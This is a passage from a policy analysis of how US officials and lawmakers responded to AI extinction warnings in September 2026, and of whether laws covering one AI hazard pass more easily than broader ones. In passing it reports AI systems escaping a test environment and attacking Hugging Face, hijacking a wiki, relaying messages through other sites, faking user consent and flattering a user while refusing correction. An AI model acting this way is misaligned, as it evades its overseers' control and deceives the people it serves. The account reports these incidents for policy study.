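The poll is also weak evidence of a campaign. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The gap was 43 percentage points then and 44 in the figures Sacks cited. If the donors' money had turned Americans against AI in between, the gap should have widened.

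### How much these cases can tell us

None of these cases meets all three tests for wholesale dismissal. That doesn't show that wholesale dismissal is rare, because the cases are a handful of English-language statements from two countries, chosen because they are famous. Politicians are guarded at televised hearings, and an official who privately decides that AI risk is science fiction and lets a pathogen rule lapse leaves no speech to check. The selection could also overstate dismissal, since a search for words like "doomer" will find the most scornful remarks and miss the officials who judged each risk separately.

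Hung and colleagues' survey of federal documents doesn't settle the question, because a bill rarely records which arguments its drafters rejected. A better study would cover every hearing on AI over several years, or a random sample of them. Researchers would record each scenario that a speaker rebutted, each conclusion drawn from the rebuttal, and what happened afterwards to measures against other hazards. They would also have to record omissions separately from rejections, or the May 2023 hearing would look like a dismissal of extinction risk.

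At least two people should code each transcript, because readers of the same hearing can come away with different impressions. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the July 2023 hearing as focusing a surprising amount on existential risk. The press release on that hearing from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, began with election security. After the May hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, also put elections in its headline, along with company liability. A study based on press releases would therefore find less discussion of extinction than one based on transcripts.

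## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

Witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearings had described several dangers, so senators could choose which to discuss. In September 2026, Washington had to respond to a warning that was mainly about extinction. It came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

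### What the warners said would happen

The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, also over safety, had drawn about 6 million. Paddo argues that Coxon's post spread further because senior people still working at the companies agreed in public. That is plausible, but the July attack on Hugging Face had also given the public a reason to pay attention.

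Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduced two of Coxon's later posts. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks. The table shows how much each person said about how AI would cause the harm.

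| Person | What they said | Route to harm in that statement |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Companies are racing to "self-improving superintelligence". Systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire power and resources | Self-improvement, hacking and growing power, without saying who would direct the systems |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%, and there is no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence | A misaligned superintelligence, by implication |
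| Anna Wang, Anthropic | Nobody has a workable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself | Self-improvement, with no later steps |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction could happen "in the next few years" | None |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Unsure about literal extinction, but AI could go badly in a number of ways | None in particular |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | None |

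Those who said how AI might cause extinction described loss of control, or the self-improvement that might lead to it. Coxon told CNN that today's models didn't frighten him, but the idea of AI making itself more intelligent did. But a system that can "hack anything" would also be useful to criminals, and a reader could take his posts as a warning about either loss of control or criminal misuse.

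The posts also skip most of the steps between a capable system and everyone's death. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack can't by itself establish the probability of extinction. A forecast for 2030 also needs arguments that people will deploy the dangerous systems by then and that those systems will defeat every safeguard. Davila Montenegro still sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks, and notes that Coxon wrote "could".

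Another critic, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For a flood, these would be the chance of high water, the value of the houses in its path, and the share of that value the water would destroy. In the AI warnings, the exposure includes every human life, but the only hazard named is "AI". Benthall took the essay's title from a phrase of Marks's and asks what could be as bad as extinction. Existential risk also covers permanent collapse and disempowerment, which would answer the question, but Marks's phrase doesn't name them.

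According to paddo, Coxon's sixth post suggested that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone was supposed to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he had written in an essay published the day before that pacing AI development did not mean halting it. People who shared a fear of extinction thus disagreed about the remedy, and a politician who accepted the warning would have had to choose between remedies.

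### Trump's "hoax"

President Trump first responded on September 10, when reporters asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that he worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

Four days later Trump went much further in six posts on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocking the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. He compared the fear to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. In another post, quoted in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), he said an AI takeover, the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad" were a hoax. According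 to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The same day, he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that on September 21 he likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about the climate, and promised to speed up work on superintelligence.

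Trump did pick out one scenario, the robot takeover, but he said it was false without giving any argument about how AI works. His comparison with climate warnings is about the record of the people giving the warnings. It fails even as an argument about their record, because the evidence supports the climate scientists and because Coxon and Hubinger didn't make the climate forecasts.

His conclusion covered far more than robots, since "all other things bad" includes every other harm. If the president's judgement is the only guardrail needed, rules on pathogens and fraud are unnecessary too. On the wording alone, this is the clearest case among the officials discussed so far of moving from one scenario to a conclusion about every safeguard.

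But Trump also gave a different reason in the same post. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had used it against Amodei. If existing law is enough, new guardrails are unnecessary even if the dangers are real. This argument is reasonable for fraud, which is a crime with or without AI. It is much weaker for pathogens, because prosecution after an outbreak comes too late, and a government that wants to prevent one needs to know what a model can do before its release. In his June executive order, Trump directed prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI but specified that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing of models, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

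That order of events also makes it hard to say that the argument about robots prevented any particular safeguard. Trump opposed licensing three months before Coxon resigned, so he didn't need the hoax to justify it. The posts may have discouraged other Republicans from acting, but Solender had already reported on September 11 that the party's leaders in Congress were showing little urgency. The episode is therefore an example of an overbroad conclusion, but not clearly of a safeguard lost because of one.

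### Attacks on the warners' motives

Several Republicans questioned why the companies were asking for regulation. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said much of what he had heard sounded like "rent-seeking" by giant companies that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses had often asked him for regulation because they didn't want competition.

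This is a fair suspicion about Amodei or Sam Altman, whose companies might benefit from rules that smaller firms can't afford, but it fits Coxon badly. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. It is less clear whether the ban he suggested would benefit the leading companies, because it would stop them from improving their models but might also protect their lead.

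Trump's charge contradicts Cruz's. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump asked why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated, and in posts quoted by RTL Today he said that regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right, the companies were asking for something that would hurt them, which would make their warnings more credible, whereas if Cruz is right, the same rules would make them richer. Who is right depends on which rules the companies get, so neither charge can be assessed without looking at a specific proposal.

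Scott also said that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill their families. This is a criticism of the warners' consistency. It applies with some force to Hubinger, who kept working at Anthropic, but Coxon had acted on his own warning by leaving.

Senator Ted Budd asked whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. He opposed slowing down because China wasn't slowing down, but he wanted to make sure the companies were "focusing their engineering effort on safety". Although he was suspicious of those giving the warnings, he didn't conclude that the technology was harmless. Cruz's views were also more mixed than his charge suggests. According to paddo, he had earlier called Coxon's thread "scary as hell".

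Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". On their podcast, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. There is some evidence of coordination. The Wall Street Journal quoted Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared, and three AI-policy accounts shared that post within 15 minutes. Paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo. The timing shows that Coxon wanted publicity, but it isn't evidence about whether a self-improving AI would be safe.

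A memo that circulated in the White House in late September had even less to do with the content of the warnings. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House, who says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built its network. The memo objects to the movement's concern for foreigners, shrimp and possible machine minds. Amodei has denied belonging to the movement. Even if he were a member, being wrong about those concerns wouldn't make him wrong about what a company's models do when they escape from a test.

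### The Pentagon official and the Terminator op-ed

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon at a defence industry conference on September 10. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) describes him as pushing back against rising fears about AI. The fullest account of his remarks, 杨's Chinese-language *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, reports him saying that it was easy to fall into a "doom loop" in which AI puts 40% of Americans out of work and then destroys humanity. He thought Coxon had condensed every fear into one well-written post, and that the underlying fear was of data centres and of change. He expected free markets, industry cooperation and engagement with the government to reduce any harms.

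Michael joined two independent scenarios. Mass unemployment is a structural risk that could happen without misaligned AI, and a superintelligence could escape from its operators in a country with full employment. He gave no reason to doubt either one. His remedy is also too general, because a company loses business when its product fails its customers, but market pressure is much weaker when the product serves a customer well and harms somebody else, as a good hacking tool does.

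He too had an interest in the dispute, because he had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its models. The two sides were in court, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. His interest is a reason to check his claims about Anthropic, just as the companies' interests are a reason to check their claims about regulation.

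The R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a newspaper column by Steven Greenhut, moves from film robots to chatbot laws. Greenhut, who works for the free-market think tank, opens with Coxon's warning and then describes unsettling conversations with an AI agent. The agent flattered him, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and refused to correct a false statement about a book even after he said he was its author. He writes that this helped him understand the push for laws that protect children and require chatbots to disclose what they are. California's governor had just signed some laws of this kind.

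He opposes those laws anyway, because he expects them to produce lawsuits over vague language, delay useful products and shield big companies from startups. These objections concern the laws' likely effects, and their merit doesn't depend on any comparison with *The Terminator*. So the column isn't a wholesale dismissal, despite its title.

It comes closest in two places. After listing his objections, Greenhut adds that "the robots won't care anyway", judging a law meant to protect children by whether it would stop a killer machine. He later argues that legislatures struggle to reform even the computer systems that handle driving licences, so they can't control systems whose creators don't understand them. That is a serious difficulty for a law against loss of control, but it has little bearing on a disclosure rule, because a company can tell users that they are talking to a machine without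 knowing how the machine works.

Greenhut doesn't really rebut the extinction scenario either. He says it is unclear how AI would cause doomsday, then passes on four suggestions from an AI agent, including engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. He also cites a British research group's count of 1,664 "real-world loss of control incidents" in 2026. In one, an AI agent inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent. That is disturbing but far from an irreversible loss of control, and it shows that the count depends heavily on the definition of "loss of control."

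### Critics who kept the other dangers

Some people who thought the extinction warnings were exaggerated still said that other AI dangers were real. *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026), a conservative column, calls the panic a ploy by AI companies to form a cartel. Strom thinks people should worry instead about political control of information, fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks, weapons development and economic disruption. He writes that a hostile country with a good model could do serious damage without any rogue AI.

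Strom attacks motives but rejects only one scenario, which shows that questioning motives needn't lead to dismissing every risk. However, he is too quick to conclude that the recent hacking incidents show only that machines told to hack can be very successful. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, which nobody wanted them to do, so the attack on Hugging Face is also evidence for the scenario he sets aside.

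On the left, Biddle (2026) made a version of the distraction argument in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accusing the technology world of being too busy with "imaginary doomsday scenarios" to notice a real one that had arisen between nuclear powers. Biddle and Strom disagree about much, but each used doubt about one disaster as a reason to pay more attention to another.

The top Democrat on one House committee came closer to dismissing the subject. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is the loss of trust that Critch and Krueger feared, and it came from a member of the party that was generally keener to regulate. Yet the lawmaker didn't oppose all action, and thought Congress needed to understand AI better. The lawmaker supported a special committee on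 it, partly because it would spare the lawmaker's own staff the work.

Trump's administration wasn't united behind the word "hoax" either. Raw Story, citing The Atlantic, reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Trump's posts therefore don't fully reflect what his officials believe, though they may determine what those officials can propose.

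### Proposals in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's first post. Solender found that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking to reduce its risks.

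Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting a bill he had introduced with Moran that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Like the argument that people could switch off a superintelligent AI, the bill addresses loss of control but not fraud.

Senator Bernie Sanders did the most to keep the warning on the agenda. He arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had just told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was not unreasonable. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra is an independent researcher who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

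The choice of speakers avoided two of the weaknesses in Coxon's posts. Cotra could describe things AI systems had already done. After the attack, OpenAI's models had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites. Because nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, a sceptical senator couldn't easily dismiss the briefing as a company's request for protection. But Sanders advertised it as being about the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", which still grouped a recent incident with a hypothetical catastrophe.

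On September 23, Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban is stricter than the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which could be lifted if certain conditions were met.

The two halves of the bill depend on different beliefs. A senator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to vote for the ban, but might still want a department that could deal with fraud or unsafe products. Because both are in one bill, that senator may reject the department along with the ban. Sanders might answer that a department without the ban would be too weak to stop the danger he cares about most.

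Very little of this could become law quickly. When Solender wrote, the House had four working days left before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres and had given no sign of a wider effort on AI. Many Democrats were talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

### Dismissal, action or polarisation

The warning didn't cause officials to dismiss AI risk as a whole. It produced more calls for action than any earlier episode, and most of the sceptics quoted that month still named some danger or safety measure they took seriously. Trump's posts are the main exception, but they repeated his existing position on regulation.

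It is harder to show that the warning caused the action. Paddo notes that Sanders was working on a pause bill before Coxon resigned, and Lieu's kill-switch bill was also under way. The Hugging Face attack had been worrying people for weeks. Four days after Coxon's first post, Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it at once. Coxon probably sped up the response, but an official who acted in late September could have been responding to any of these.

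The argument became more partisan in some ways. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing for four years. With elections weeks away, both parties had reasons to emphasize their differences. But views didn't split neatly along party lines. Luna and Moran are Republicans, and the lawmaker who thought Coxon had lost credibility is a Democrat. On September 24, Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern.

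Public opinion had begun to turn before the September warnings. Polls reported by Fortune found majority opposition to data centres in February and March, though this may have had more to do with electricity bills than with fear of extinction. Measuring Coxon's effect would require polls that asked the same people about several AI dangers separately, before and after September 8. If concern about extinction rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, the warning or Trump's reply to it probably polarised them. If Republicans' support for rules on fraud or pathogens also fell, the damage would have spread to dangers that Coxon never meant to put in doubt.

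In early December, three months after the warning, its supporters had won a great deal of attention and several proposals but no federal law. Bills on advanced AI were still pending in Congress.

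## Laws that cover one hazard and laws that cover many

If critics defeat AI laws by dismissing every risk together, a law against one hazard should be easier to pass than a law against several. For example, ridiculing fears of killer robots does not weaken the case for a bill about fake nude photographs. Lawmakers have tried both kinds since 2024, and the results support this idea less than one might expect.

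### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines four kinds:

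- "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
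- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of similar severity

The first two are mainly misuse. The third could be an accident or a loss of control, depending on why the model did it. Neither extinction nor superintelligence appears in the definition, and $500 million of damage is far less severe than extinction.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, nevertheless told Wiener that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". In her letter (House Science Committee, 2024), she complained that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

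Lofgren mislabeled the risks as "existential", but she didn't dismiss them all together. She also addressed the hazard in the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models leading to mass casualties or weapons, and cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor. She objected that the tests developers were supposed to use did not exist yet, and that companies might stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. She supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

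Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that opponents regularly called the bill's supporters "doomers" with fears out of *The Terminator*, and that such risks were "not the focus of this legislation". He intended the bill to address dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. Most of the definition fits that description, but the third kind of harm and the shutdown requirement address systems that act on their own.

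He also pointed out that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time, while Congress often combines them. Other bills that session dealt with election deepfakes, watermarks and automated decisions, so anyone who complained that SB 1047 ignored deepfakes was objecting that it hadn't been combined with other bills.

### A study of extinction in a letter about weapons

Eight industry and policy groups came closer to dismissing all the risks together when they asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they quoted the clause on weapons and called the harms "entirely theoretical", arguing that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties and that a new study had concluded that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity".

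The first reason concerns the right hazard, although the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about a new technology. The second reason concerns a different hazard. The researchers had tested whether language models develop abilities that nobody taught them, and concluded that the apparent new skills came from memory, command of language, and the ability to copy examples in the user's request. They inferred that a model would not unexpectedly develop dangerous plans of its own.

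In the University of Bath's press release (2024), the researchers did not extend this conclusion to misuse. Harish Tayyar Madabushi said it was important to address fake news and fraud, though he thought it premature to regulate because of existential threats. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The eight groups used the researchers' narrow rejection to argue against a bill on weapons.

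A model without new skills could still coach a novice through steps that textbooks leave out, which was the danger Dario Amodei had described to the Senate. The groups could reply that the study has some bearing on weapons, since such a model is unlikely to invent a new pathogen. But the study also predicted that such models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, and that prediction now looks wrong. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay for Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak points to an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry.

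Most of the letter dealt with other matters, such as compliance costs and the difficulty of working out the market price of computing power. Other opponents also focused on cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said it would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", Fortune (2024) reported. Some of California's members of Congress made both complaints. They criticised the bill for focusing on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglecting more immediate ones such as deepfakes, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

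### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but he said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and size of their training. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

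Newsom's second objection applied a test for accidents to a bill that was mostly about misuse. Asking where a system operates helps identify likely accidents, because a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a video game. But it does little to identify misuse, since someone who wants a pathogen can use a general-purpose chatbot at home, and the request may look like a student's homework question.

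This merges risks more subtly than jokes about robots do, but it doesn't dismiss all of them. Newsom rejected a particular remedy and mentioned that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. His message may not give all his reasons, since the bill was the technology industry's main lobbying target in California that year. But he left no sign that the eight groups' claim about existential threats influenced him.

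### What changed in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. *SB 53* (2025), from the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that this is true of what companies must do, but much less true of the hazards the bill covers.

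| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Their creation or use with a model's help | Expert-level help from a model |
| Cyberattacks | By a model, or by people with precise instructions from one | By a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Systems acting on their own | Serious crimes, with limited oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user |
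| Size of the harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in most cases | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back models with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |

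SB 53 names loss of control more plainly than SB 1047 did. If separating the hazards had rescued the bill, we would expect the new version to omit loss of control, since it was the easiest hazard to mock. The cyberattack clause, however, is narrower. It seems to exclude a criminal who supervises an AI system through each step of a break-in, although this kind of misuse is much better documented than an AI system escaping human control.

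The reporting rules cover loss of control less fully. Lawmakers required developers to report several types of incident only when the incident causes actual harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally have to report it only if the model had used deception in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

As further concessions, the legislature dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0. It had passed SB 1047 by 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

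Some companies also changed their positions. Anthropic had given SB 1047 cautious support and became the first major developer to endorse SB 53 (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, though Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, notes that neither openly championed it. Government Technology lists both among the bill's most vocal opponents, so their approval may have come only after they lost.

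Two of the eight groups behind the 2024 letter, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also opposed SB 53. An Andreessen Horowitz executive praised some of the bill's provisions but objected that it still regulated how companies develop the technology. These opponents consistently objected to the regulation of developers.

### A law against intimate deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with a single, easily understood harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, under federal law, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409–2, according to ZwillGen's *New Federal Law Says to "Take It Down"* (2025). President Trump signed it in May 2025.

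Its Republican sponsor was Ted Cruz, who later suspected AI companies of using extinction warnings to get rules that kept out competitors. Cruz said a Texas teenager, Elliston Berry, had inspired the bill. People could understand what had happened to her without a theory of machine intelligence. Someone made a deepfake of her when she was 14, and Fortune (2025) reports that Snapchat refused to remove it for nearly a year.

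But the measure was just as separate from other AI risks in 2024, when House Republican leaders did not bring it to a vote. Deseret News (2025) credits the change to the support of Melania Trump, who met members of Congress and made the issue a priority of her public work. So separating the hazard from others wasn't enough to get a law passed, even for a harm with real victims and very few defenders.

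The Take It Down Act requires companies to remove nonconsensual intimate images, and Congress rarely imposes such duties on internet firms. Some technology companies still endorsed it, according to NACo's *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*. Removing these images costs money but threatens no important product. Critics worried instead that the law's broad wording could lead websites to censor lawful material, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes*.

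### The June 2026 order on hacking

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also singles out one hazard, AI-assisted cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it had found thousands of flaws. The government wanted to see such models early enough to repair important systems before criminals could attack them.

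The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies design classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about models they are still building.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
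4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals or power companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty, and the executive order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a company might still find it harder to win government contracts.

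Even this order nearly failed. Trump had planned to sign a similar one on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, after the White House had invited the heads of AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, and some in the industry wanted 14. Otherwise the two texts were almost the same. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director, concluded that Sacks may have won the delay but lost the larger dispute.

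The order doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The following month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. The section is of little use in such a case because it is written for cases where a person used the AI to break in.

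The classified tests might help more. A model needs hacking skills to break out of a developer's network, so a test designed to protect hospitals from criminals would also measure one of the abilities that loss of control requires. It would not show whether the model was inclined to use that ability against its developer.

Three months later Trump called AI doom a hoax. He may have thought of hacking as a separate danger, or the order may have been so weak that he never had to decide whether the two were separate. Others treated the order as a statement about AI in general. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in California Insider, welcomed the news that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat" but complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing about it.

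### Four risks in one European code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers several hazards in one document but has developers assess each one separately. It tells developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It also tells them to look for others. For each risk, the developer has to work out how the harm could happen and what level of risk would be unacceptable.

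This resembles the scheme Amodei proposed to the Senate in 2023. A developer that proved its model would never resist control would still have to check whether the model helps people make nerve gas. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

Developers' reactions suggest that the mixture of risks was not the main obstacle. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers all four risks, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter and complained of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the AI Act.

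### Whether separating the hazards helped

Laws that cover one hazard appear to have done well, but their narrow focus may not be the reason, because they also required less of the companies that build AI than broader laws did.

| Measure | Hazards | Burden on AI developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Several | Audits, shutdown ability, liability | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Several | Publishing plans and reporting incidents | Law |
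| TAKE IT DOWN Act | One | Almost none, since the removal duty falls on websites | Stalled in 2024, law in 2025 |
| Draft order, May 2026 | One | Voluntary access for up to 90 days | Withdrawn |
| Signed order, June 2026 | One | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | In force |

The two California bills covered similar hazards and differed mainly in what they required, and only the less burdensome one became law. The two versions of Trump's order covered the same hazard, and he signed the one with the shorter review. In both cases, the less burdensome version succeeded, while the range of hazards barely changed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act succeeded on its second attempt because it had gained a powerful supporter, so burden doesn't explain every outcome either.

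A proper test would vary the number of hazards while keeping the burden on developers the same, and none of these comparisons does that. For example, a legislature could consider two bills with SB 1047's audits and liability, one covering only pathogens and the other covering everything on Wiener's list. If the pathogen bill did much better, that would be some evidence that separating hazards helps. Nobody has run that experiment, and I expect developers would fight both bills.

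Wiener wrote that California's 2024 session began with over 50 bills related to AI and that about 30 were still under consideration in August. The "over a dozen" bills on specific risks that Newsom signed therefore came from a much larger pool, and a narrow subject evidently did not guarantee success. These figures don't show how many of the failed bills were narrow or how much they would have cost.

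Present harm is another possible explanation. Legislators could meet the victims of deepfakes, and Mythos had found flaws in real software. A bill could also cover loss of control alone, but before July 2026 its supporters would have had little evidence beyond laboratory tests.

### What separate laws can miss

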